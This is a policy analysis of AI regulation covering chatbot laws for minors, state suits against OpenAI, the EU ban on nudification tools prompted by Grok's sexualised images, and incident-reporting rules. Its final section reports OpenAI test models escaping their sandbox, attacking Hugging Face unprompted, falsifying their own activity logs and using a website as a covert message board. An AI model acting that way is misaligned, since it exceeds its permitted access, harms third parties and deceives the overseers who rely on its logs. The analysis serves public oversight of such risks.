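No published trial seems to have tested whether break reminders, memory limits or age checks reduce self-harm among chatbot users. The available evidence concerns loneliness, time spent and accuracy.

The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminders may do little because many users already know they are talking to a machine, and that the reminders could distress people who feel they have nobody else. They base this argument on related research and did not test the reminders themselves. Still, it suggests that legislators adopted the three-hour reminder because it was easy to draft.

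The case for limiting time is a little stronger. In a 2025 experiment, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 adults to different kinds of ChatGPT conversation for four weeks. People who used ChatGPT more each day reported more loneliness, more dependence and less contact with others. The researchers randomised the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to chat more. Nobody has shown that two hours a day is the right limit for a teenager.

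The evidence is stronger for California's rule against discouraging breaks, at least as a way to reduce use. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps and found that more than a third of the replies used emotional tactics, such as guilt, to keep the user talking. In experiments with adults, such replies led people to send up to 14 times more messages after saying goodbye.

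Age checks can fail through error or evasion. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested software that estimates age from a photograph of a face. The best algorithm was wrong by an average of 3.1 years on visa photographs, too much to reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Lang and colleagues (2025) found that in American states that required age checks for pornography, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a site that did not comply rose by 48%. If teenagers react to chatbot rules in the same way, some will move to apps with weaker safeguards.

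### Objections from privacy and free speech

A company has to check adults' ages too in order to identify children. An identity document or face scan creates sensitive data, and people may avoid asking a chatbot about their health if they think someone could identify them. New York addresses this with its anonymous option and by requiring companies to delete age data immediately after the check, unless other legal duties apply. California's phone signal reveals even less but is easier to fool. Parental alerts raise another privacy problem, for instance when a child tells a chatbot about violence at home. California lets a company withhold an alert that risks serious harm to the child, though the company may not know enough to judge the risk.

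The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, criticized New York's bill as vague and likely to discourage useful AI for young people. Its *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (Sepe, 2026) asked the state to protect only users under 13, to avoid restricting teenagers' access to information. That limit would have excluded both Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version covered tutoring, language-learning and accessibility tools that pose none of the dangers of a companion chatbot. The final law exempts some single-purpose tools but could still cover a general homework assistant.

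It is an open question whether the chatbot laws are constitutional. In a 2011 case about violent video games, the Supreme Court held that minors have free-speech rights and that a state cannot restrict what they see merely because it dislikes the content. The Court upheld age checks for pornography in 2025, but that case concerned material that states may keep from children. Supporters of the chatbot laws can argue that the laws regulate a product's design rather than anyone's ideas, and Judge Conway's ruling gives that argument some support.

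California's law seems easier to defend in court than New York's because its rules on session length, notifications, audits and data do not depend on what a chatbot says. New York's law bans chatbots from expressing personal opinions, even harmless ones. California's AB 2839, on election deepfakes, failed in court partly because it restricted too much speech.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

State attorneys general are already suing before the new laws take effect. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had sued in June. All of the eight states' attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

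The states suing OpenAI mainly claim that it described ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They cite conversations that allegedly encouraged suicide, violence or delusions, and argue that OpenAI made its models flattering and humanlike to make users dependent on them. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

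These suits rely mainly on consumer protection law, which is older than chatbots and generally forbids misleading claims about a product. A state can therefore try to win by proving that OpenAI's safety claims were deceptive, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The approach has worked against social media. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child protections to settle claims by nearly every state, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

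OpenAI replied that it already has protections for teenagers and wants rules that apply to the whole industry. It said teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. OpenAI can fairly cite these figures against any suggestion that most teenagers are dependent on ChatGPT, but they don't resolve the families' concerns, because an average can stay low while a small number of users spend hours a day on it in distress.

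### Federal action

Congress has held hearings but left most of the rule-making to the states. Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified to the Senate in September 2025. The following month Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. LaCasse reports that twelve states had passed some form of consumer chatbot safety law by July 2026. Companies complain about the differences between these laws.

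In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Google's parent company and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. This type of inquiry gathers information and does not itself accuse a company of breaking the law.

President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and in December 2025 he ordered officials to propose a federal law that would override many state rules but not lawful child-safety protections. States that want to regulate chatbots therefore have a political reason to write their laws about children, even though several of the suits against OpenAI concern adults.

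## Grok's sexualised images and the European ban

The chatbot laws of California and New York protect people from what a chatbot writes to them, but Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, harmed people who had never used it. Grok has its own account on X, a social network in the same corporate group, and uses it to reply to posts. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users told Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the resulting images publicly. Before the end of 2026, the European Union had banned AI systems that produce such images without adequate safeguards.

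### Eleven days on X

On 24 December 2025, X added a button that let users edit any picture on the site with Grok, whether or not the poster agreed. Requests to put women in bikinis spread quickly, and some users asked for transparent fabric or sexual poses. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times later counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account over nine days, up from roughly 300,000 in the previous nine. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, users worked from ordinary photos posted online, and the victims included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, adds that some of the pictures showed children suffering physical harm.

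Three organisations estimated how many of the images were sexual. AI Forensics, a European research group, examined about 20,000 images from the last week of December. The New York Times used image-recognition software on a large sample from early January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled the result up to the 4.6 million that Grok posted in 11 days.

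| | Period | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear | 65% | 3 million |

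The Center also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children. This figure comes from only about 100 pictures in its sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle overstates this as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The number is a central estimate, not a minimum, and the Center's definition included swimwear, so some of the pictures may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. The three studies could not establish from the pictures how many of the adults had consented. They also covered only Grok's public account, so they leave out anything people made privately in the separate Grok app.

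### What xAI changed in January

*Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported on 7 January that Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and minors. On 9 January X began letting only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account. Other users could still reach the same tools through the edit button and the Grok app. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

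On 14 January X announced stronger restrictions. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers, and X would block users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal.

Fewer sexualised images appeared in public, but the private app still produced them. In two rounds of tests in the second half of January, Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues, all clothed, and often told Grok that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second.

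According to internal documents Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The January changes support part of this argument. X blocked bikini requests on its public account three weeks after launching the edit button, so it could probably have blocked them before the launch.

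### Blocks in Asia

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within the week. No other government stopped the images so directly. All three had restored access by 1 February, after the company promised safeguards, and then depended on the company to keep its promises. Officials can block a chatbot quickly because they do not first have to prove which company broke which duty, but a block also cuts off every harmless use.

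### Ofcom and the limits of the Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself. On 12 January it opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023 (Ofcom, 2026). The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, reassess that risk before making significant changes, take steps to keep such content from users, and remove it quickly. Illegal content includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site.

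The Act regulates services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that a conversation between one person and a chatbot that does not search the web falls outside the first two groups. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for letting an image spread, but not xAI for creating an identical image in the standalone app. At most, it could examine whether xAI needed age checks to keep children away from pornography.

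In February and March Ofcom's researchers tested Grok on X with accounts they controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), describes the case as it stood on 14 October. Ofcom had discovered that accounts without a verified age could sometimes open age-restricted pornography on X. The company fixed this fault, which did not directly involve Grok. Ofcom then paused the child-protection part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. Nine months after opening the investigation, it had reached no provisional or final findings, and it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

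### The Commission and the data protection authorities

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. This EU law requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X assessed Grok's risks before building it into the platform.

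Vergnolle's study of the three annual risk reports X had published found that none assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. X also treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling minors' access to the platform, which does not protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December, and it faces heavy pressure from the US administration to enforce the law less strictly.

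Data protection law can apply even to images made privately in the Grok app, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether or not anyone shares the edited version. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X on behalf of the EU, opened an inquiry two weeks later.

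### The Take It Down Act

The United States already had a federal law on intimate deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic AI-made one. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

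Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, so the removal duty began on 19 May 2026, four months after the peak of the Grok images. The duty would have helped individual victims in January, but it works much better against a person who posts one image than against a machine that posts thousands an hour. The Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image. At the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, Grok's account would have published about 545,000 more sexualised images in that time. The Act does not require developers to prevent their systems from making the images. It also covers only images that show uncovered private parts or sexual conduct, so it excludes ordinary bikini pictures.

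| Authority | Law | Images made privately in the Grok app | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | National blocking powers | Covered | Access restored by 1 February 2026 |
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Not covered, apart from age checks for pornography | Open; narrowed on 14 October 2026 |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Covered only if the app counts as part of X or a related system | Open in early December 2026 |
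| British and Irish data protection authorities | Data protection law | Covered | Inquiries opened in February 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Take It Down Act | Not covered until someone publishes them | Removal duty in force since 19 May 2026 |

### How the ban entered the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 required certain deepfakes to carry a label but did not ban tools for making sexual ones. The Commission's November 2025 draft of the Digital Omnibus, which proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, did not ban these tools either.

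The Grok images appeared while this proposal was before the EU's legislators. Belgium's digital minister, Vanessa Matz, backed what became known as the "Grok amendment", according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). In the European Parliament, the Irish member Michael McNamara, who led work on the proposal, championed the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The Parliament and the member states each added a ban to their negotiating positions in March 2026 and reached a deal in May. The Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June, with 174 abstentions. Members voted on the whole package at once, so the abstentions do not show how many had doubts about the ban.

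Supporters of a ban could add it to the Omnibus, a bill already in progress. A separate proposal would probably have taken much longer. Legislators also had a deadline, the original August start of the high-risk duties. In Kingdon's terms, the incident supplied the problem when the political process was already open. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, less than a year after X introduced the edit button.

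### What the ban prohibits

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Point (ba) covers intimate material made without consent, and point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Both apply to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service, or using it.

Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows that person in sexually explicit activity. The preamble's list of intimate parts includes exposed buttocks and female breasts. "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, so a believable nude set on the moon would count, but a cartoon would not. An edit to a picture that is already intimate counts only if it exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity, so brightening the picture is allowed.

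The person shown must have given free, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent to the making of that material. Posting a holiday photograph on X is not consent to a nude version of it, and consent to one image does not extend to others. The safeguards on a tool intended for intimate images should include a way to collect and prove consent. Under point (bb), consent is irrelevant, and the exception is for activity that national law permits, such as police work or testing a model's safeguards.

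A provider, meaning the company that develops a system or has it developed and offers it under its own name, can break the ban in two ways:

- It offers a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material.
- It offers a system with another purpose, but users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse.

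The second route is the relevant one for Grok. A one-line request was enough to produce sexualised images, as users had shown millions of times. The preamble gives examples of safeguards: removing harmful material from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting certain uses, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also respond when it observes or hears that people are getting around them.

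A user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the prohibited material, so generating a nude by accident is not a violation. The AI Act calls users "deployers", and its definition excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. The case of a teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph is therefore left to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the public sharing of such images.

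### The bikini gap

The ban would not have covered much of what Grok produced in January. Its preamble excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts or show explicit activity. A picture of someone in transparent fabric could still be banned, but one of someone in an ordinary bikini would not be. The published estimates group both kinds together, so they cannot show what share of the images the ban would have covered.

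The drafters had reasons for this limit, since a wider rule could have covered apps that let customers try on swimwear, which the preamble expressly protects. The preamble also defends the ban as a proportionate restriction on free expression because it is closely tailored, and a ban on images of people in any revealing clothing would be harder to defend that way. But a woman suffers much of the same humiliation when strangers publish a fake image of her in a bikini and a sexual pose. British law goes somewhat further, because its definition of an intimate image can include a person shown in underwear. The EU could have covered non-consensual images of people in sexual poses and minimal clothing, and kept an exemption for shopping tools.

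### Fines and who imposes them

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face at most €140,000, while a company with €10 billion could face €700 million. The lower limit makes sense for a start-up that misjudged its filters, but it is harder to defend for a small business whose purpose is to make nude images of people, although authorities can also take an illegal system off the market.

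National authorities enforce most of the ban, but the Commission's AI Office supervises systems built into very large platforms, as well as most systems whose provider belongs to the same group as the underlying model's developer. Grok fits both descriptions, so a case against it would not depend on whether a particular member state has appointed a regulator.

Two details of the amending regulation could weaken such a case. First, the preamble makes risk assessments under the Digital Services Act the starting point for AI inside a very large platform, and X left Grok out of its assessments. The AI Office can still investigate breaches itself. Second, authorities need the company's consent to use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other. Evidence the Commission has collected since January might therefore be unavailable for an AI Act case unless X consents or the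 AI Office obtains it again.

### The first days of the ban

In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. Belgium plans to give its telecommunications regulator the central role and has set aside money for the work. According to The Brussels Times, the necessary law still had no date for a parliamentary vote. Matz, the minister responsible, who had backed the Grok amendment, blamed the delay on Belgium's decision to involve several sector regulators, each of which must be formally appointed.

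On the afternoon of 2 December, the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to research for the Parliament's Green group reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The other site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. Most of these operators did not withdraw voluntarily when the ban began, but a first-day count is little guide to how enforcement will work, since authorities need time to build a case.

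The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says the Commission sent requests for information to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta on the same day. It asked how they had assessed the risk of spreading nudification apps and what they were doing to prevent it. The requests rely on the Digital Services Act, not the new ban. They may achieve more than fines, because an anonymous operator outside Europe can ignore a fine but loses customers if its tool disappears from app stores and search results. Victims can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

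Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new prohibition before it had finished enforcing its existing law. This is a strong point for Grok on X, because the Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risk. It is weaker for the standalone Grok app and small nudification sites, because the duty to assess systemic risks applies only to very large platforms and search engines. The ban places a duty on the maker of the tool, even if nobody ever posts the image. Regulators cannot use it to punish xAI for what happened in January, before it applied, so the Digital Services Act case remains the Commission's main way to hold X responsible for that incident.

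### Britain's narrower ban

The British government announced a ban on nudification tools on 18 December 2025, six days before X introduced the edit button. Ministers had in mind dedicated apps, which advertise that they can undress anyone in a photograph. On 12 January the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament that the government would put the ban in its Crime and Policing Bill. She described it as a ban on applications whose only purpose was nudification.

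Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, objected that such a ban would miss a general-purpose system like Grok. She was right, because Grok also answers questions and writes code, so undressing people is not its only purpose. A sole-purpose test would also be easy to evade, because the operator of a nudification site could add a tool for changing backgrounds and claim that the site had two functions.

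The same bill used a better test in its offence on AI tools for child sexual abuse images, which applied to anything "made or adapted" for creating them. This test covers a tool built for abuse even if it has other functions, and it covers someone who retrains an ordinary image model for that purpose. But it would not cover the developer of a general system who had merely neglected its safeguards. The second route in the EU ban does cover that developer, because it does not depend on what the developer intended.

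Britain filled the gap with other laws. Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody shares it. That month the government also promised to bring all chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content.

A man who uses the standalone Grok app to make a nude picture of a colleague commits a crime in Britain even if he keeps it to himself. But under the Online Safety Act as it stood in February, Ofcom could not investigate xAI for creating the picture. In the EU, xAI would be liable if its safeguards were inadequate, while the man's liability would depend on national law. In the United States, the Take It Down Act would not apply to either unless he published the picture.

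### Is "reasonable and adequate" too vague?

The European approach depends on how regulators and courts interpret "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A company that risks 7% of its turnover can fairly expect to know in advance what the law requires, but the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble allows measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If a filter had stopped 99% of the three million sexualised images that the Center estimated, 30,000 would still have appeared, and neither phrase settles whether that would be good enough.

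The standard is even less certain for developers who publish their models for anyone to download. These developers cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies, and users can retrain a model to stop it refusing requests. The ban does not cover a system that produces the material only after "significant technical modification", but it is unclear whether a few hours of retraining would qualify. The preamble says only that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the developer released the system.

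Supporters of a flexible standard can reply that a precise list of safeguards would soon be out of date. In January, users avoided explicit words by requesting transparent swimwear, for example, so a legal duty to block certain terms would have failed within days. A list can also protect a negligent company, which could install every required safeguard and keep operating while the images continued to appear. A standard tied to the state of the art becomes stricter as the technology improves, without a new law.

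This is a good argument against a fixed list of techniques, but companies could still be given a precise test. The steamboat law of 1852 required boilers to pass a pressure test but did not specify how to build them. The Commission could publish a procedure for testing image systems, with a varied set of hostile requests and a maximum failure rate, and revise the requests and the rate every year.

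Such a test would naturally belong in the guidelines. The Commission published a draft on the day the ban began and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so companies have to obey the rule before they have final guidance on it. The delay matters mainly for a developer that has invested in safeguards but still sees one hostile request in a thousand succeed. A system like Grok in early January, which produced sexualised images of strangers on request, would fail any sensible reading of the standard.

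## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach and incident-reporting laws

In July 2026, a group of AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Unlike a robotaxi or a companion chatbot, these models were not serving customers at the time. California already required developers to report critical safety incidents, but state officials said the breach did not qualify. OpenAI did report it to the European Union, though commentators disagree about whether the company had to.

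### The breach and its disclosure

OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test to measure how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. They left the test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test's answers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to take a series of actions on their own toward a goal, took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

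Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and counted more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own testing, which it announced on 21 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the breach unprecedented and promised a technical report. OpenAI later published the report and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, conduct their own limited inquiry. The groups found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs.

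Most incident laws are written for harm caused by products in use. A robotaxi carries its operator's name, and a grieving parent can usually find out which chatbot their child was using. Hugging Face could see that something was attacking it, but OpenAI had the information that linked the attack to a test. Regulators therefore depend on the developer even more when a model causes harm during a test than when a product causes harm.

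### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". The table compares the breach with each of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

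| Kind of incident in SB 53 | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or changing or removing them, that results in death or bodily injury | The agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but no theft of a frontier model's weights has come to light | Death or injury, and apparently the weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Models carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control | Harm on a catastrophic scale |
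| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its models | Death or injury |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents falsified parts of their logs | Perhaps the increase in catastrophic risk |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The breach met the cyberattack and evasion criteria but fell far short of the thresholds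 for casualties and property damage.

The breach came closest to the reporting threshold under the deception category, which requires no actual harm. Falsifying logs is deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. SB 53 excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. KQED therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it writes that the law excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running. An official could still conclude that the deception did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Hundreds of agents jointly attacked another company, which is some evidence of such a risk, though the agents were seeking test answers and hurt nobody.

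Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but it is not the only reasonable one. METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, after the hearing, which gave officials a good reason to revisit the deception category. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is fair, since an employee's stolen password does not call for an AI law, but in this case the models were the attackers.

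The breach fell outside the law because of the high reporting threshold, not because it happened during testing. The legislature had considered models used inside the company. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development as well as its deployment, the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But such a model could still break into another business without meeting the threshold for a report.

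The public would have learned little from a mandatory report. On the form, a developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and states whether the incident involved internal use. The report is exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only a yearly summary without names. Still, a confidential report would have given officials grounds to question OpenAI without waiting for the company's own account. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

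### The vetoed bill and Senator Wiener's claim

SB 53 was San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate frontier developers. The legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, keep the ability to shut a model down, and assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure. OpenAI opposed it. Some technology executives called its premise science fiction, and eight members of Congress from California told Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind it were hypothetical.

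Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he argued that rules only for the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" and that the bill ignored whether a company had deployed a system in a high-risk setting. He then turned to a group of experts. Their report proposed the approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

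SB 53 follows that approach. Newsom signed it in September 2025, after legislators had softened it to meet industry objections. It does not require a shutdown mechanism or an outside audit, and it defines incidents more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Under SB 1047, an event that increased the risk of a grave harm could be reportable, while SB 53 generally requires the harm to have occurred. Ziosi explains that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. By that standard the threshold is too high, because the breach produced the kind of evidence legislators wanted.

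Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach because there were several ways to trigger it. The final text of the bill mostly supports him. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about an "artificial intelligence safety incident", defined as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

- a model autonomously behaved in a way that no user had requested
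- someone stole, misused or gained unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the weights escaped
- technical or administrative controls failed critically
- someone used a model without authorisation to cause or enable critical harm.

The breach fits two of the four descriptions of a reportable incident, those covering autonomous behaviour and failed controls. OpenAI had asked for hacking only inside the test. None of the four descriptions required an injury, and the reporting duty had no exception for models under evaluation.

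OpenAI could still have disputed that the breach "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, a term the bill reserved for harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain attacks and crimes. The company might have argued that the breach revealed what the models could already do and made no catastrophe more likely. California could have replied that models capable of hacking are more dangerous on the open internet than inside a sealed test. California's argument seems better. The 72 hours to report would have started once OpenAI had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Wiener is therefore probably right that OpenAI would have had to report the breach, provided its models were large and expensive enough for the bill to apply.

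It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and further precautions against loss of control. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and an auditor might have asked why testing continued. But an annual audit could easily have taken place in a different month, and a shutdown mechanism is useful only after someone realises it is needed.

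Asked about the veto, Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, pointed to SB 53 and said it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The legislature can amend the Act, but the yearly review that the Act requires is limited to which models and developers it covers and does not include the definition of an incident.

Newsom's objection to a law covering only the largest models was weak in this case, because the attackers were among OpenAI's most capable systems. The objection is stronger for smaller models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device. Neither of Wiener's bills would have required a report about a model that small.

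### The European duty to report serious incidents

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to track serious incidents. They must report these incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident requires one of four results, and the breach does not fit any of them neatly.

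Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health. Hugging Face matters to many developers, but its service probably doesn't count as critical infrastructure, and the company stopped the attack before it caused any irreversible disruption. If the agents reached personal data, the incident might arguably have breached duties that protect fundamental rights, but in July it was unclear whether they had taken customer or partner data. The remaining possibility is serious harm to property, and the damage to Hugging Face's compromised systems could qualify, depending on how much damage counts as serious.

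Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that the definition arguably would not cover the attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, also lists serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them.

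OpenAI had good reason to notify the AI Office whatever the definition meant, because the guidance and the code both supported disclosure. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI would have gained little by staying silent. The AI Office could also impose fines from 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

By 18 September, OpenAI had filed no formal report on either of two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, outside researchers reported that agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. The lack of formal reports suggests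 that the company reads "serious" fairly narrowly. That reading may well be correct when an agent misuses a website without damaging it or exposing personal data. If so, the AI Office hears about such a case only if the developer volunteers it or an outsider finds it.

The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that this creates a further difficulty when a model escapes during a test. The exemption fits an unreleased model better than one already on sale, and a test that runs on another company's servers is no longer purely internal, but the Act does not clearly settle either point. The Commission could avoid part of the problem by relying on a developer's separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg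 that the incidents might count as a failure to meet that duty, though legal experts have questioned whether the Act extends that far.

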